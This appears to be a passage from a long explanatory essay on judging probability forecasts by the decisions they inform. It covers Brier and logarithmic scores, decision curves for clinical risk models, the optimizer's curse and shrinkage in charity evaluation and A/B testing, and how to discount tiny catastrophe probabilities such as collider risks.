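The full Brier score has the same interpretation. When an event happens, everyone whose threshold t was above the forecast p did not act and missed a gain of G = 1 − t. Averaged over all thresholds, the missed gain is (1 − p)²/2. When the event doesn't happen, everyone whose threshold was below p acted and suffered a harm of H = t, which averages p²/2. These averages are half the two terms of the Brier score. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) states the result in this form, and Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, avoid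 the factor of one half by setting the total stakes at 2. A forecaster's Brier score is therefore twice the average loss of the people who use her forecasts, compared with people who know the outcome in advance.

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) extended the connection to proper scoring rules in general, building on a formula that Emir Shuford and colleagues published in 1966. Apart from some irregular cases, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of decision losses over all thresholds, and every such weighted average is a proper scoring rule. The rules differ only in how much weight they give each threshold. Levinstein explains a threshold's weight as the likelihood of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by how much is at stake in the decision. Equal weights give the Brier score. The logarithmic score gives a threshold t the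 weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%.

Levinstein uses fire insurance to show why neither weighting is right for everything. A person who thinks her house has a 1% chance of burning down in the next year will pay far more for insurance than one who thinks the chance is 0.01%, so differences near 0 matter, as they do under the logarithmic score. But nobody would act differently on one in a million than on one in ten million, and the logarithmic score keeps giving differences more weight as the probabilities approach 0.

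Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that were right. It treats a wrong yes and a wrong no as equally bad, so it depends only on which side of 50% each probability falls. The overconfident forecaster's accuracy is 70%, since 35 of the 50 events she called likely happened and 35 of the 50 she called unlikely didn't. Correcting her probabilities to 70% and 30% leaves her accuracy unchanged. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, two on machine learning and one on its fairness and accountability. They found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and that fewer than 15% of the papers used a proper scoring rule.

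Some users also lose far more than the average over all thresholds. With total stakes of 1, the average user of the overconfident forecaster's predictions loses 0.02 per event in the 90% group, but a user with an 80% threshold loses 0.1 and one with a threshold just under 90% loses almost 0.2. Neither could learn this from the forecaster's Brier score.

### Thresholds near 0 and 1

The more harm an action would do if the prediction were wrong, the closer its threshold is to 100%. With G = 1 and H = 49, the threshold is 98%. If a forecaster says 99% and such events happen 95% of the time, the predicted value of acting is 0.99 − 0.49 = +0.5, the same as in the earlier example. The actual value is 0.95 − 2.45 = −1.5. The 4-point error at this threshold causes a loss three times as large as the 20-point error did at the 80% threshold.

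A decision with a threshold near 1 for one outcome has a threshold near 0 for the opposite outcome. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50. Someone who skips it saves 1 if nothing goes wrong and is worse off by 49 if the disaster happens, because she loses 50 but saves the 1. Skipping it is therefore an action with G = 1 and H = 49, and she needs to be 98% sure that nothing will go wrong. This means she should take the precaution if the probability of disaster is above 2%.

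The Brier score barely registers the error of saying 99% when the true probability is 95%. That error adds 0.0016 to a forecaster's average score, a twenty-fifth of what saying 90% when the true probability is 70% adds. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds about a quarter as much as the second. This is a reason to use the logarithmic score when a forecast will guide drastic decisions, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the two scores can rank methods for combining forecasts differently because of it.

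Records are also least informative for probabilities near 0 or 1. If the events a forecaster rates at 99% really happen 95% of the time, she still has a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20 right. Rejecting the 95% figure at the conventional 5% level would take 59 such forecasts without a miss. Even a long list of forecasts near 0 may contain little information, since only about one event should occur in 100 forecasts of 1%.

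Medical researchers often run into this problem. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts serious aneurysms of the heart's arteries in patients with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The model agreed well with the observed frequencies at estimated risks of up to 10%, where most of the patients were, but it overestimated the higher risks. A doctor whose threshold for treatment was 28% or more would have done no better using the model than treating nobody. *Clinical phenotypes and risk stratification for limb-threatening outcomes in acute compartment syndrome* (2026) tested models that predict which patients with a dangerous build-up of pressure in a limb will need an amputation. The models appeared to help at some very high thresholds, but the researchers gave that result little weight because the test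 data included only 42 amputations. An amputation can't be undone, so a surgeon might well want a very high threshold, where the data were least informative.

### Decision curves

A Brier score averages over all thresholds, but a doctor deciding whether to use a risk model may care about only a few of them. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin developed a method for this situation in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They count how many people the model would lead a doctor to treat at a given threshold, and sort them into true positives (TP), who have the disease, and false positives (FP), who don't. Each true positive gains G and each false positive costs H. Dividing the total by G and by the number of patients n gives the net benefit:

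net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The second term contains the factor t/(1 − t) because that factor equals H/G. At a threshold of 20%, it is 1/4, so four false positives cancel one true positive. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so an increase of 0.01 is equivalent to finding one more case in every 100 patients with no additional false positives.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. It normally includes two other lines, for treating everyone and for treating no one, because a doctor could follow either policy without a model. Treating no one always has a net benefit of 0. The next table applies the method to the overconfident forecaster's 100 events, half of which happened, with "acting" in place of "treating".

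| Threshold | Never act | Always act | Act on her forecasts (90% and 10%) | Act on corrected forecasts (70% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0 | −1.50 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | −9.00 | 0 | 0 |

Following her forecasts is better than always acting or never acting at thresholds between 30% and 70%. Never acting would be better between 70% and 90%, and always acting would be better between 10% and 30%. The drastic option with G = 1 and H = 4 falls in the 70% to 90% range. The table also shows why she had the same Brier score, 0.25, as the man who always said 50%. Anyone who follows him always acts or never acts, depending on the threshold. With equal stakes, her followers' gains over his at thresholds from 30% to 70% exactly equal their losses at the others.

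Millard and colleagues show that at any single threshold, net benefit and the decision loss behind the Brier score always favor the same model. Net benefits at different thresholds are harder to combine because the gain from a true positive is fixed at 1, while the harm from a false positive grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1. This is why "always act" reaches −9 in the last row. A simple average would mostly reflect the highest thresholds.

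Melissa Assel, Daniel Sjoberg and Vickers objected in 2017, in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, that the Brier score's average includes thresholds no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues accept the point and average the loss over a plausible range only. They tested this on models that predict breast cancer, used to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. One model, trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had a much worse ordinary Brier score than the other three (0.0415 against 0.0263), but its average loss over the recommended range was 18% lower. A hospital that chose by Brier score would have picked a worse model for this decision.

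### When a risk model is worse than no model

In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) call a model clinically harmful at a threshold if its net benefit there is lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one. To find out when miscalibration makes a model harmful, they simulated populations of 500,000 patients in which between 1% and 70% had the disease. They distorted perfectly calibrated risks in four ways, making them all too high, all too low, too extreme, or not extreme enough.

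Miscalibration lowered the net benefit in every case, though not always by enough to make the model harmful. Models that overestimated risk were sometimes worse than treating no one when the threshold was above the disease rate. Models that underestimated risk were sometimes worse than treating everyone when the threshold was below it. Models whose risk estimates were too extreme could fail in both ways, like the overconfident forecaster. Miscalibration had the least effect at thresholds close to the disease rate, and it had less effect on models that were better at ranking patients by risk.

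Models whose risks were not extreme enough were never harmful. Suppose a forecaster says 60% and 40% when the correct figures are 70% and 30%. Someone who acts only above 65% will wrongly do nothing when the correct figure is 70%. She misses a gain but does as well as someone who never acts. Forecasts that are too moderate lead people back to the policy they would have followed without a forecast, while exaggerated ones can do harm because they lead people away from it.

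Van Calster and Vickers also found the problem in real data. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain cancer, but the operation does no good if the remaining tissue is benign. The researchers built a model of the chance that it is benign from 150 Norwegian patients and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. Among the Norwegians 52% had benign tissue, but only 27% of the Americans did, and the model's estimates for the Americans were far too extreme. At thresholds from 65% to 90%, using the model was worse than operating on everyone. That range includes a surgeon who thinks leaving cancer in place is four times as bad as an unnecessary operation, and who would therefore skip the operation only if the chance of benign tissue was above 80%. Recalibrating the model removed the harm, but the researchers worked out the correction from the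 same 315 patients they tested it on, so it may work less well on new patients.

They found similar cases in other people's studies. A version of the Framingham score, which estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke, overestimated the ten-year risk for a large group of British patients and was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and above. Among men referred for a prostate biopsy, one model was harmful at some thresholds below the cancer rate of 40.7% because it underestimated the risk. Another overestimated the risk, which made it harmful at some thresholds above that rate.

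Calibration rules out this kind of harm. Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015), in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models*, conclude that "moderate" calibration, which means that the observed frequency matches each estimated risk, guarantees that decisions are not harmful. This follows from the "no regrets" property, since treating everyone and treating no one are among the rules that can't beat trusting the forecasts. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) adds that a model can avoid harm without moderate calibration, and that the guarantee applies only to patients as a whole.

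A model can be calibrated for patients overall and still be wrong for a subgroup. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients with an estimated risk of 80% are ill, but only 10 of the 25 men among them are. If doctors treat patients whose estimated risk is above 50%, they will treat all 25 men. Only 40% of these men are ill, which is below the threshold, so it would be better to treat none of them.

### Tests from 2026

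Recent studies have found both harmful and harmless miscalibration. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a model developed on one US health survey with data from another. Among the tenth of people with the highest estimated risks, all above 50%, only 40% to 45% had diabetes. The model beat both simple policies at thresholds from 10% to about 18%, the range that doctors typically use for diabetes screening, but above 18% its net benefit was negative. At that threshold a model breaks even with about 4.6 false positives for each true one, so this one must have been producing more. The model was useful for deciding whom to screen, but using it to decide who should get a treatment with serious side effects would have been worse than treating no one.

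*Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults*, another 2026 study, applied a fall-risk model to a new group, working-age adults using mental health and learning disability services. Throughout the range of thresholds from 10% to 25%, the original model was already better than both simple policies, and recalibration raised its net benefit only slightly. So a miscalibrated model can still be worth using at thresholds where its errors don't change many decisions.

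A model can also be calibrated and add almost nothing to a decision. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, a 2026 study of models that predict how patients' illnesses will develop, describes one that was fairly well calibrated on a new group of patients but gave nearly all of them a similar low risk. Most thresholds fell outside that narrow range. At those thresholds the model would have led to the same decision for everyone, so doctors would have done about as well without it. Models that spread patients over a wider range of risks were more useful in another group.

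## Why do options chosen for their high estimated value tend to disappoint?

The errors described so far came from the forecaster or the model, but the person choosing can introduce another. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate from several will tend to overrate it, even if the estimates are not biased toward optimism. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and proposed a correction. The correction works well for people with records of many similar choices but is much harder to justify for everyone else.

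### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose three options are all truly worth 0. An analyst estimates the value of each, and her errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Her estimate of any single option is right on average, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because the option that comes top usually has a positive error. Whoever picks that option therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. This is the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. A planner who funds the project with the best forecast should expect it to fall short for this reason, even if the forecasts have no other flaw.

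The overestimate grows with the number of options. For N equally good options, Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives it as

average overestimate = σ × m(N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.85 for 3 options, about 1.54 for 10, 2.04 for 30 and 2.51 for 100.

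This can push a bad option past its threshold. Take ten copies of the earlier drastic option (gain 1, harm 4, threshold 80%), each of which would really succeed 70% of the time and so lose 0.5 on average. Suppose the probability estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A person considering only one option has a 16% chance of getting an estimate above 80% and wrongly going ahead. With ten options, the chance that at least one estimate is above 80% rises to 82%. The highest estimate averages about 85%, which makes that option look worth +0.27.

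In practice, options usually differ in true value, which weakens the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but an error in the simulation made the curse appear to shrink much too quickly as the gaps widened. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures after Tim Nieman, a consultant, pointed out the error.

| Gap between options, in standard deviations of the error | Average overestimate, 2006 version | Average overestimate, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
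|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, a person picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates her pick by 0.54 on average. She tends to overestimate even the best option when she picks it, because it is more likely to rank first when its estimate is too high.

Even unbiased estimates can reliably mislead. Estimates are unbiased if options truly worth 2 get estimates that average 2. But the person choosing sees only the estimates, so she needs options with an estimate of 2 to be worth 2 on average. This property is calibration, applied to values instead of probabilities, and unbiased estimates generally lack it. If true values and errors both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, options with an estimate of 2 are worth only 1 on average.

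### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a description of how the true values of such options are likely to be distributed before anyone studies a particular one. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the result is a weighted average:

adjusted value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. This adjustment is called shrinkage, and it moves noisier estimates further toward the prior mean.

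Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 0.5, so α is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and its adjusted value is 2.4. Option B has an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 3, so α is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 and its adjusted value is 1.0. After the adjustment, A ranks above B. On these assumptions, B's estimate is expected to be 9 points too high, and the chance that B is the better option is only about 9%.

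If every option has the same prior and the same size of error, shrinkage multiplies all the estimates by the same α, so the ranking doesn't change, though the person choosing still learns to expect less. The ranking changes only when some estimates are less reliable than others, as with A and B.

In February 2026 the blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated an evaluator choosing among 30 charities. The true effects had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. The evaluator typically overestimated the top-ranked charity by about 50 lives, or 25%, but picked the best one more than half the time. Then titotal made half the charities speculative, with errors four times as large but true effects no better on average. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of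 the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Always choosing the well-studied charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

Shrinkage multiplied the well-studied estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. The evaluator then chose a well-studied charity about 90% of the time, made the right choice between the two kinds about 75% of the time, and saved more lives than with any of the other strategies. Speculative options don't always deserve a penalty, because the multiplier, α, depends on the ratio of error to true variation. If the speculative charities' true effects had also varied four times as much, both kinds would have had an α of 0.8.

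### Karnofsky's argument about charity

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this reasoning to donations in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticized donors who multiply several rough guesses to get a value per dollar, then treat the result as the expected value because it seems as likely to be too low as too high. Such donors have no reason to prefer a solid estimate to a shaky one. If they could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but made a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, they would have to choose the research. Charities would also have an incentive to hide the details of their work, since details might reveal that they were achieving less than the theoretical estimate.

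In his simplest illustration, Karnofsky compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with the same problem by giving each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. With that formula, three 5-star reviews produce a rating of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

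Charities don't have review counts, so Karnofsky used bell curves and the shrinkage formula. He concluded that donors should generally prefer a charity with strong evidence that it does a lot of good to one with weak evidence that it does far more. He also used the formula to argue against proposals that rest on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. But he thought people usually couldn't apply it with real numbers, because they would have to decide which charities to count as similar. GiveWell instead relied heavily on intuition, informed by experience and checked through discussion.

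Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, which also recommended charities, replied that this was an argument against treating raw figures as expected values, not against maximizing expected value. He wrote that if someone scores 150 on an IQ test, the best prediction for a second test is below 150, and that his group already made such adjustments informally. Karnofsky answered that Giving What We Can had published claims based on unadjusted figures. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the essay, thought Ord's distinction missed part of the point. He understood Karnofsky to accept expected value as a goal but to think that writing out probabilities and payoffs was usually an unreliable way to pursue it.

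### What if the prior is untested too?

Shrinking an estimate also requires knowing the spread of the true values and the size of the errors. Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, had called the solution "rather straightforward." Chris Smith, a former GiveWell research analyst, disagreed in 2019, in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. He wrote that nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most charitable programs, and that some causes are so new that nobody could have. He called this solution a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for a simple answer to a hard problem that works only if people have something they usually lack.

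Smith also denied that Karnofsky's intuitions amounted to a prior, because anyone with a prior could write it down and do the calculation, and Karnofsky said that such calculations were rarely reasonable. Smith saw what was left as ordinary critical thinking, which he supported, but he thought that calling it a Bayesian adjustment (one that uses a prior) gave it undeserved mathematical authority.

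The comparison of A and B depends heavily on the prior. A wins only if the standard deviation of the true values is below about 1.9. If it is 3, A shrinks to 2.9 and B only to 5, so B wins. B also wins if its error is 1.5 instead of 3. David Barry did a similar calculation in a comment on Karnofsky's essay. He took a published estimate of about $100 per life saved for charities that treat a parasitic worm disease, and assumed that it described a charity at the edge of the top 5%. If the middle 95% of these charities spanned a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, a typical one would save a life for about $260. If they spanned a ten-thousandfold range, it would take about $4,500.

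In the Effective Altruism Forum thread on Smith's essay, one commenter argued that people can always set a prior, and that using it removes the curse even if others would have chosen a different one. Another replied that this only moves the problem to choosing a good prior, since several may seem equally reasonable and favor different actions. The second argument is stronger, because shrinkage removes the disappointment on average if the assumed spread and errors are right, but nobody can tell whether they are without outcomes, so the prior is another untested estimate.

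Leaving out the prior doesn't avoid the problem, though. Taking estimates at face value is the same as shrinking them with an infinitely wide prior, under which a charity a million times better than average would be no surprise. Karnofsky argued that everyone knows enough to reject such a prior, if only from the results of their own past actions. Someone who can't put an exact figure on the spread may still be able to say whether it is above or below a critical value. For A and B that value is 1.9, so someone confident that the true spread is well below it can choose A. Commenters in the thread similarly suggested favoring options that do well under many reasonable priors.

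Shrinking estimates too much is also a mistake, because it leads people to choose safe options that do little good. According to titotal, this can happen if an evaluator ignores that similar charities often share the same sources of error, since shared errors weaken the optimizer's curse. It can also happen if the evaluator has already checked the leading candidates carefully and found some of the mistakes.

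GiveWell's compromise, explained in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023), is to adjust the inputs to its calculations instead of the final result, because it thinks people have a better sense of what is plausible for an input. Its researchers doubted a study which found that treating children for intestinal worms raises their adult income by 10%, because nobody had replicated the result and the effects on schooling were small. They multiplied that effect by 0.13 and the effect of vitamin A supplements by 0.74. They left the effect of seasonal malaria drugs more or less unadjusted because the trials were good. The critic Noah Haber had proposed simulating the uncertainty and ranking programs by a pessimistic result, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell replied that this would penalize its estimates twice.

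titotal suspects that GiveWell's method still favors uncertain programs, because it adjusts each one separately without allowing for how many it compared. In theory that isn't necessary. If each adjusted figure is right on average for programs with that figure, picking the highest causes no disappointment, however many programs there were. But the adjustments have to be the right size, and GiveWell acknowledges that it doesn't know whether they are, since it never observes the true effect of deworming on income.

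### Winners in online experiments

Technology companies are much better placed to correct for the optimizer's curse because they run thousands of A/B tests a year, showing different versions of a feature to randomly chosen users and comparing the results. A company can estimate the prior from its own past tests and check the correction by repeating a test. Researchers at these companies usually call the problem the winner's curse, a name from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize.

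Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, did both at Meta. For 167 experiments that the company had repeated with new users, they measured how far each first result was from its repeat.

| Method | Average error, × 1,000 | Improvement over face value |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | 1.280 | – |
| Same shrinkage rule for all | 1.121 | 12% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 21% |

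The repeats were noisy too, so even perfect estimates of the true effects would have had an error above 0. The "same rule" method uses the formula applied to A and B, with one prior for every experiment. It shrank the biggest successes too much. The hybrid method widens the prior for experiments with unusually large results, so their estimates shrink less.

Meta's researchers also used simulations to test what happens when the prior is wrong. When the prior was right, plain shrinkage removed the bias completely, even though they kept only the experiments with statistically significant gains. When very large true effects were much more common than they would be under a bell curve, plain shrinkage did worse than taking results at face value. The hybrid method did better than face value both in that case and when the prior's average was wrong.

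Other recent papers on experiments identify the same weakness. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) notes that standard shrinkage assumes all the experiments come from a single distribution, which is often false. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) finds that using data from old tests can make an estimate worse if those tests differ systematically from the new one. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) requires at least 200 past tests from the same program for this kind of prior. Few people choosing a charity or a career have a comparable record of past results.

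A company can also avoid the curse without a prior by judging winners on data that wasn't used to choose them. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, used this method at Netflix to compare rules for deciding which changes to launch. Adding up the measured gains of past winners overstates what a rule achieved, and collecting more experiments doesn't help, because the bias depends on the number of users in each one. They instead split each experiment's users into groups, applied the rule to all but one group, measured the winner's effect on the remaining group, and repeated this for every group. Across 123 past tests, a new rule had estimated total returns 33% higher than the old one, and Netflix adopted it. The 33% comes from old experiments, so it doesn't measure what the new rule has achieved since.

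Correcting the estimates may also change what people choose to test. In *Rewarding Noise*, Kessler (2026) argues that when a company credits teams with the raw measured gains of their launches, it encourages them to run many small, noisy tests, since a few will show large gains by luck. Amazon's central testing team had supplied shrunken estimates for years, but its prior was so implausibly wide that these estimates were almost identical to the raw ones. In 2024 the team corrected the prior, and the managers of one heavily used part of Amazon's service began to base launches on the new estimates.

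Kessler compared the five months from September 2024 with the same months a year earlier. Teams ran about 15% fewer tests, and the standard error, a measure of noise, fell by more than 30%. The ratio of true variation to noise more than doubled, though the estimate for the company's main metric was imprecise. He calculates that testing became about 60% more valuable, even though teams launched less than half as many features. Amazon changed its launch criteria at the same time, so he can't attribute the gain to shrinkage alone. However, a part of the service that kept raw scores showed no such changes.

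Not everyone who picks a winner needs to correct its estimate. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities that people often confuse. Suppose the winner has an estimated value of 10 and a true value of 7, while the best option has a true value of 8. The winner's estimate is 3 above its own true value and 2 above the best option's. The difference of 1 is the regret, the value lost by choosing the wrong option. In their simulations, no single method was best for all three quantities. Uncorrected estimates were the best guide to which option to choose, but corrections mattered for predicting the value it would deliver, which people need to know when deciding whether a winner is worth its cost.

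Uncorrected estimates can rank options badly when some are much noisier than others. *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) applied shrinkage to 61 real A/B tests. The four largest results barely moved, but two other high results with extremely large variances shrank enough to change rank.

Many researchers who recommend policies make no correction. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade. In all but two, the researchers had fitted a model to data and then relied on a model to estimate how much good their chosen policy would do. Bastani and colleagues show that this method can produce large estimated benefits where none exist, even when all the usual justifications for it hold.

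## What happens when a tiny estimated probability is multiplied by enormous stakes?

A precaution that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 1 billion is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above one in a billion. With stakes this large, a choice can depend on whether a probability is one in a million or one in a billion, and no ordinary record of forecasts is long enough to tell those two apart. People usually estimate such probabilities from a chain of scientific reasoning, which may contain a mistake.

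### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that readers shouldn't simply adopt that figure, because it is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may have an unnoticed flaw.

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. If the catastrophe happens, it happens either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so

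P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. This turns the equation into

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the bar means "given". The report provides only P(X | A), the one in a billion.

Suppose the argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe with a sound argument adds only about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

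The next table applies the same two guesses to other reported probabilities.

| Probability if the argument is sound | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 2 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | just over 1 in 1 million |
| 0 | 1 in 1 million |

The adjustment barely changes ordinary probabilities, but it raises very small ones to at least one in a million. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible can't lower the probability below that, because the proof may be wrong.

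Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument can generally overstate a probability as well as understate it, but doubts about an argument should raise an estimate of one in a billion because almost any alternative is higher. For the same reason, doubts should lower a probability extremely close to 1. They limit the method to very high stakes. If a billion lives are at risk, going from one in a billion to one in a million raises the expected deaths from 1 to 1,000, but nobody needs to adjust the risk of a house fire by one in a million.

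### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues distinguish three things that can go wrong in an argument: its theory, its model and its calculations. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, such as Newton's. She also needs a model that applies the theory to this asteroid, for which she must decide, for example, whether to include the pull of the other planets. Then she has to do the calculations. The theory and the model don't have to be exactly right, only accurate enough for the question. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, then

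P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

This assumes that errors in the calculations are equally likely whether or not the theory and model are adequate. If the theory has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing and the model and calculations each have a one-in-1,000 chance, the argument has about a 0.2% chance of failing, twice as high as in the example above.

Scientists have made all three kinds of mistake. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate its age and underestimated it at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists in his day didn't know that radioactive decay generates heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software produced results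 in imperial units and another expected metric.

Ord and colleagues also collected error rates. In 2007 Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. García-Berthou and Alcaraz checked papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in 2004 and found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results.

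None of these figures is exactly the probability that the formula needs. The 11% is too high, because most of the mistakes in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were rounding and copying errors, which can leave a paper's conclusion intact. The retraction rate is probably too low, because journals retract papers only for serious flaws that somebody notices. The reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens, is also mostly medical, and physicists may make fewer mistakes. One in a thousand is still a defensible guess for P(not A) because it is partly based on a record of past errors, but there is no record at all for P(X | not A), the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

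### The collider

In 2008 physicists were about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, and some people feared it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. An earlier American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, had raised similar fears about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets.

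Physicists answered both fears by pointing to cosmic rays. These particles from space constantly hit the Moon and stars, many with far more energy than any accelerator can produce, without destroying them. Dar, De Rujula and colleagues used this reasoning in 1999 to put the risk from the American collider below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. Even if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times the reported risk.

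The argument did have a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is not enough to show that such collisions are safe, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Experts had overlooked a flaw in an argument about the end of the world, which supports the first half of Ord and colleagues' case. But when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, the risk came out lower, at under one in a trillion per year, which doesn't support the second half.

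Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the new collider would not endanger the Earth. Several theories of physics imply that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If black holes don't evaporate, they probably can't lose their electric charge either, and cosmic rays would have left charged ones lodged in the Earth long ago, which the Earth has survived. If they can lose their charge without evaporating, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

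Ord and colleagues praised these arguments but didn't think they settled the matter. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, P(X | not A) × P(not A) would have to be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. Suppose only one in 10,000 arguments this good has a serious flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it overly bold to assume that without a substantive argument. CERN went ahead, and the collider has run since 2009, with long breaks and no disaster. That record doesn't help to choose between a risk of one in a million and one in a billion, because a run without disaster was almost certain at either level.

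### Were the numbers invented?

Yudkowsky had heard a version of this argument at a conference on global catastrophic risks, and his essay on Read the Sequences about when to use probabilities is partly a reply. He objected that the speaker put a probability of at least one in a thousand on each of the argument's two parts with nothing behind either number, which he thought gave shaky reasoning "an undue air of authority." He wouldn't have objected if the speaker had said only that the physicists might be wrong and that nobody knows what would happen then.

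He proposed instead debating a general rule that would ban physics experiments whenever nobody can be absolutely certain they are safe. He expected people who considered the rule to think of more of its consequences and more of the relevant history. He also thought the numbers created a false impression that more physics could change the answer. He wrote that once someone argues that the analysis may be wrong, and that anything might happen if it is, there is "no possible physics paper that can ever get rid of it."

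This is correct if a new paper only refines an existing argument. In the table above, the result stays at about one in a million whether the physicists report one in a billion or zero. Ord and colleagues explain that a new, independent argument can lower the risk. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Multiplying that by the same one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster gives one in a billion. Adding the physicists' reported one in a billion brings the total risk to about two in a billion, down from about one in a million.

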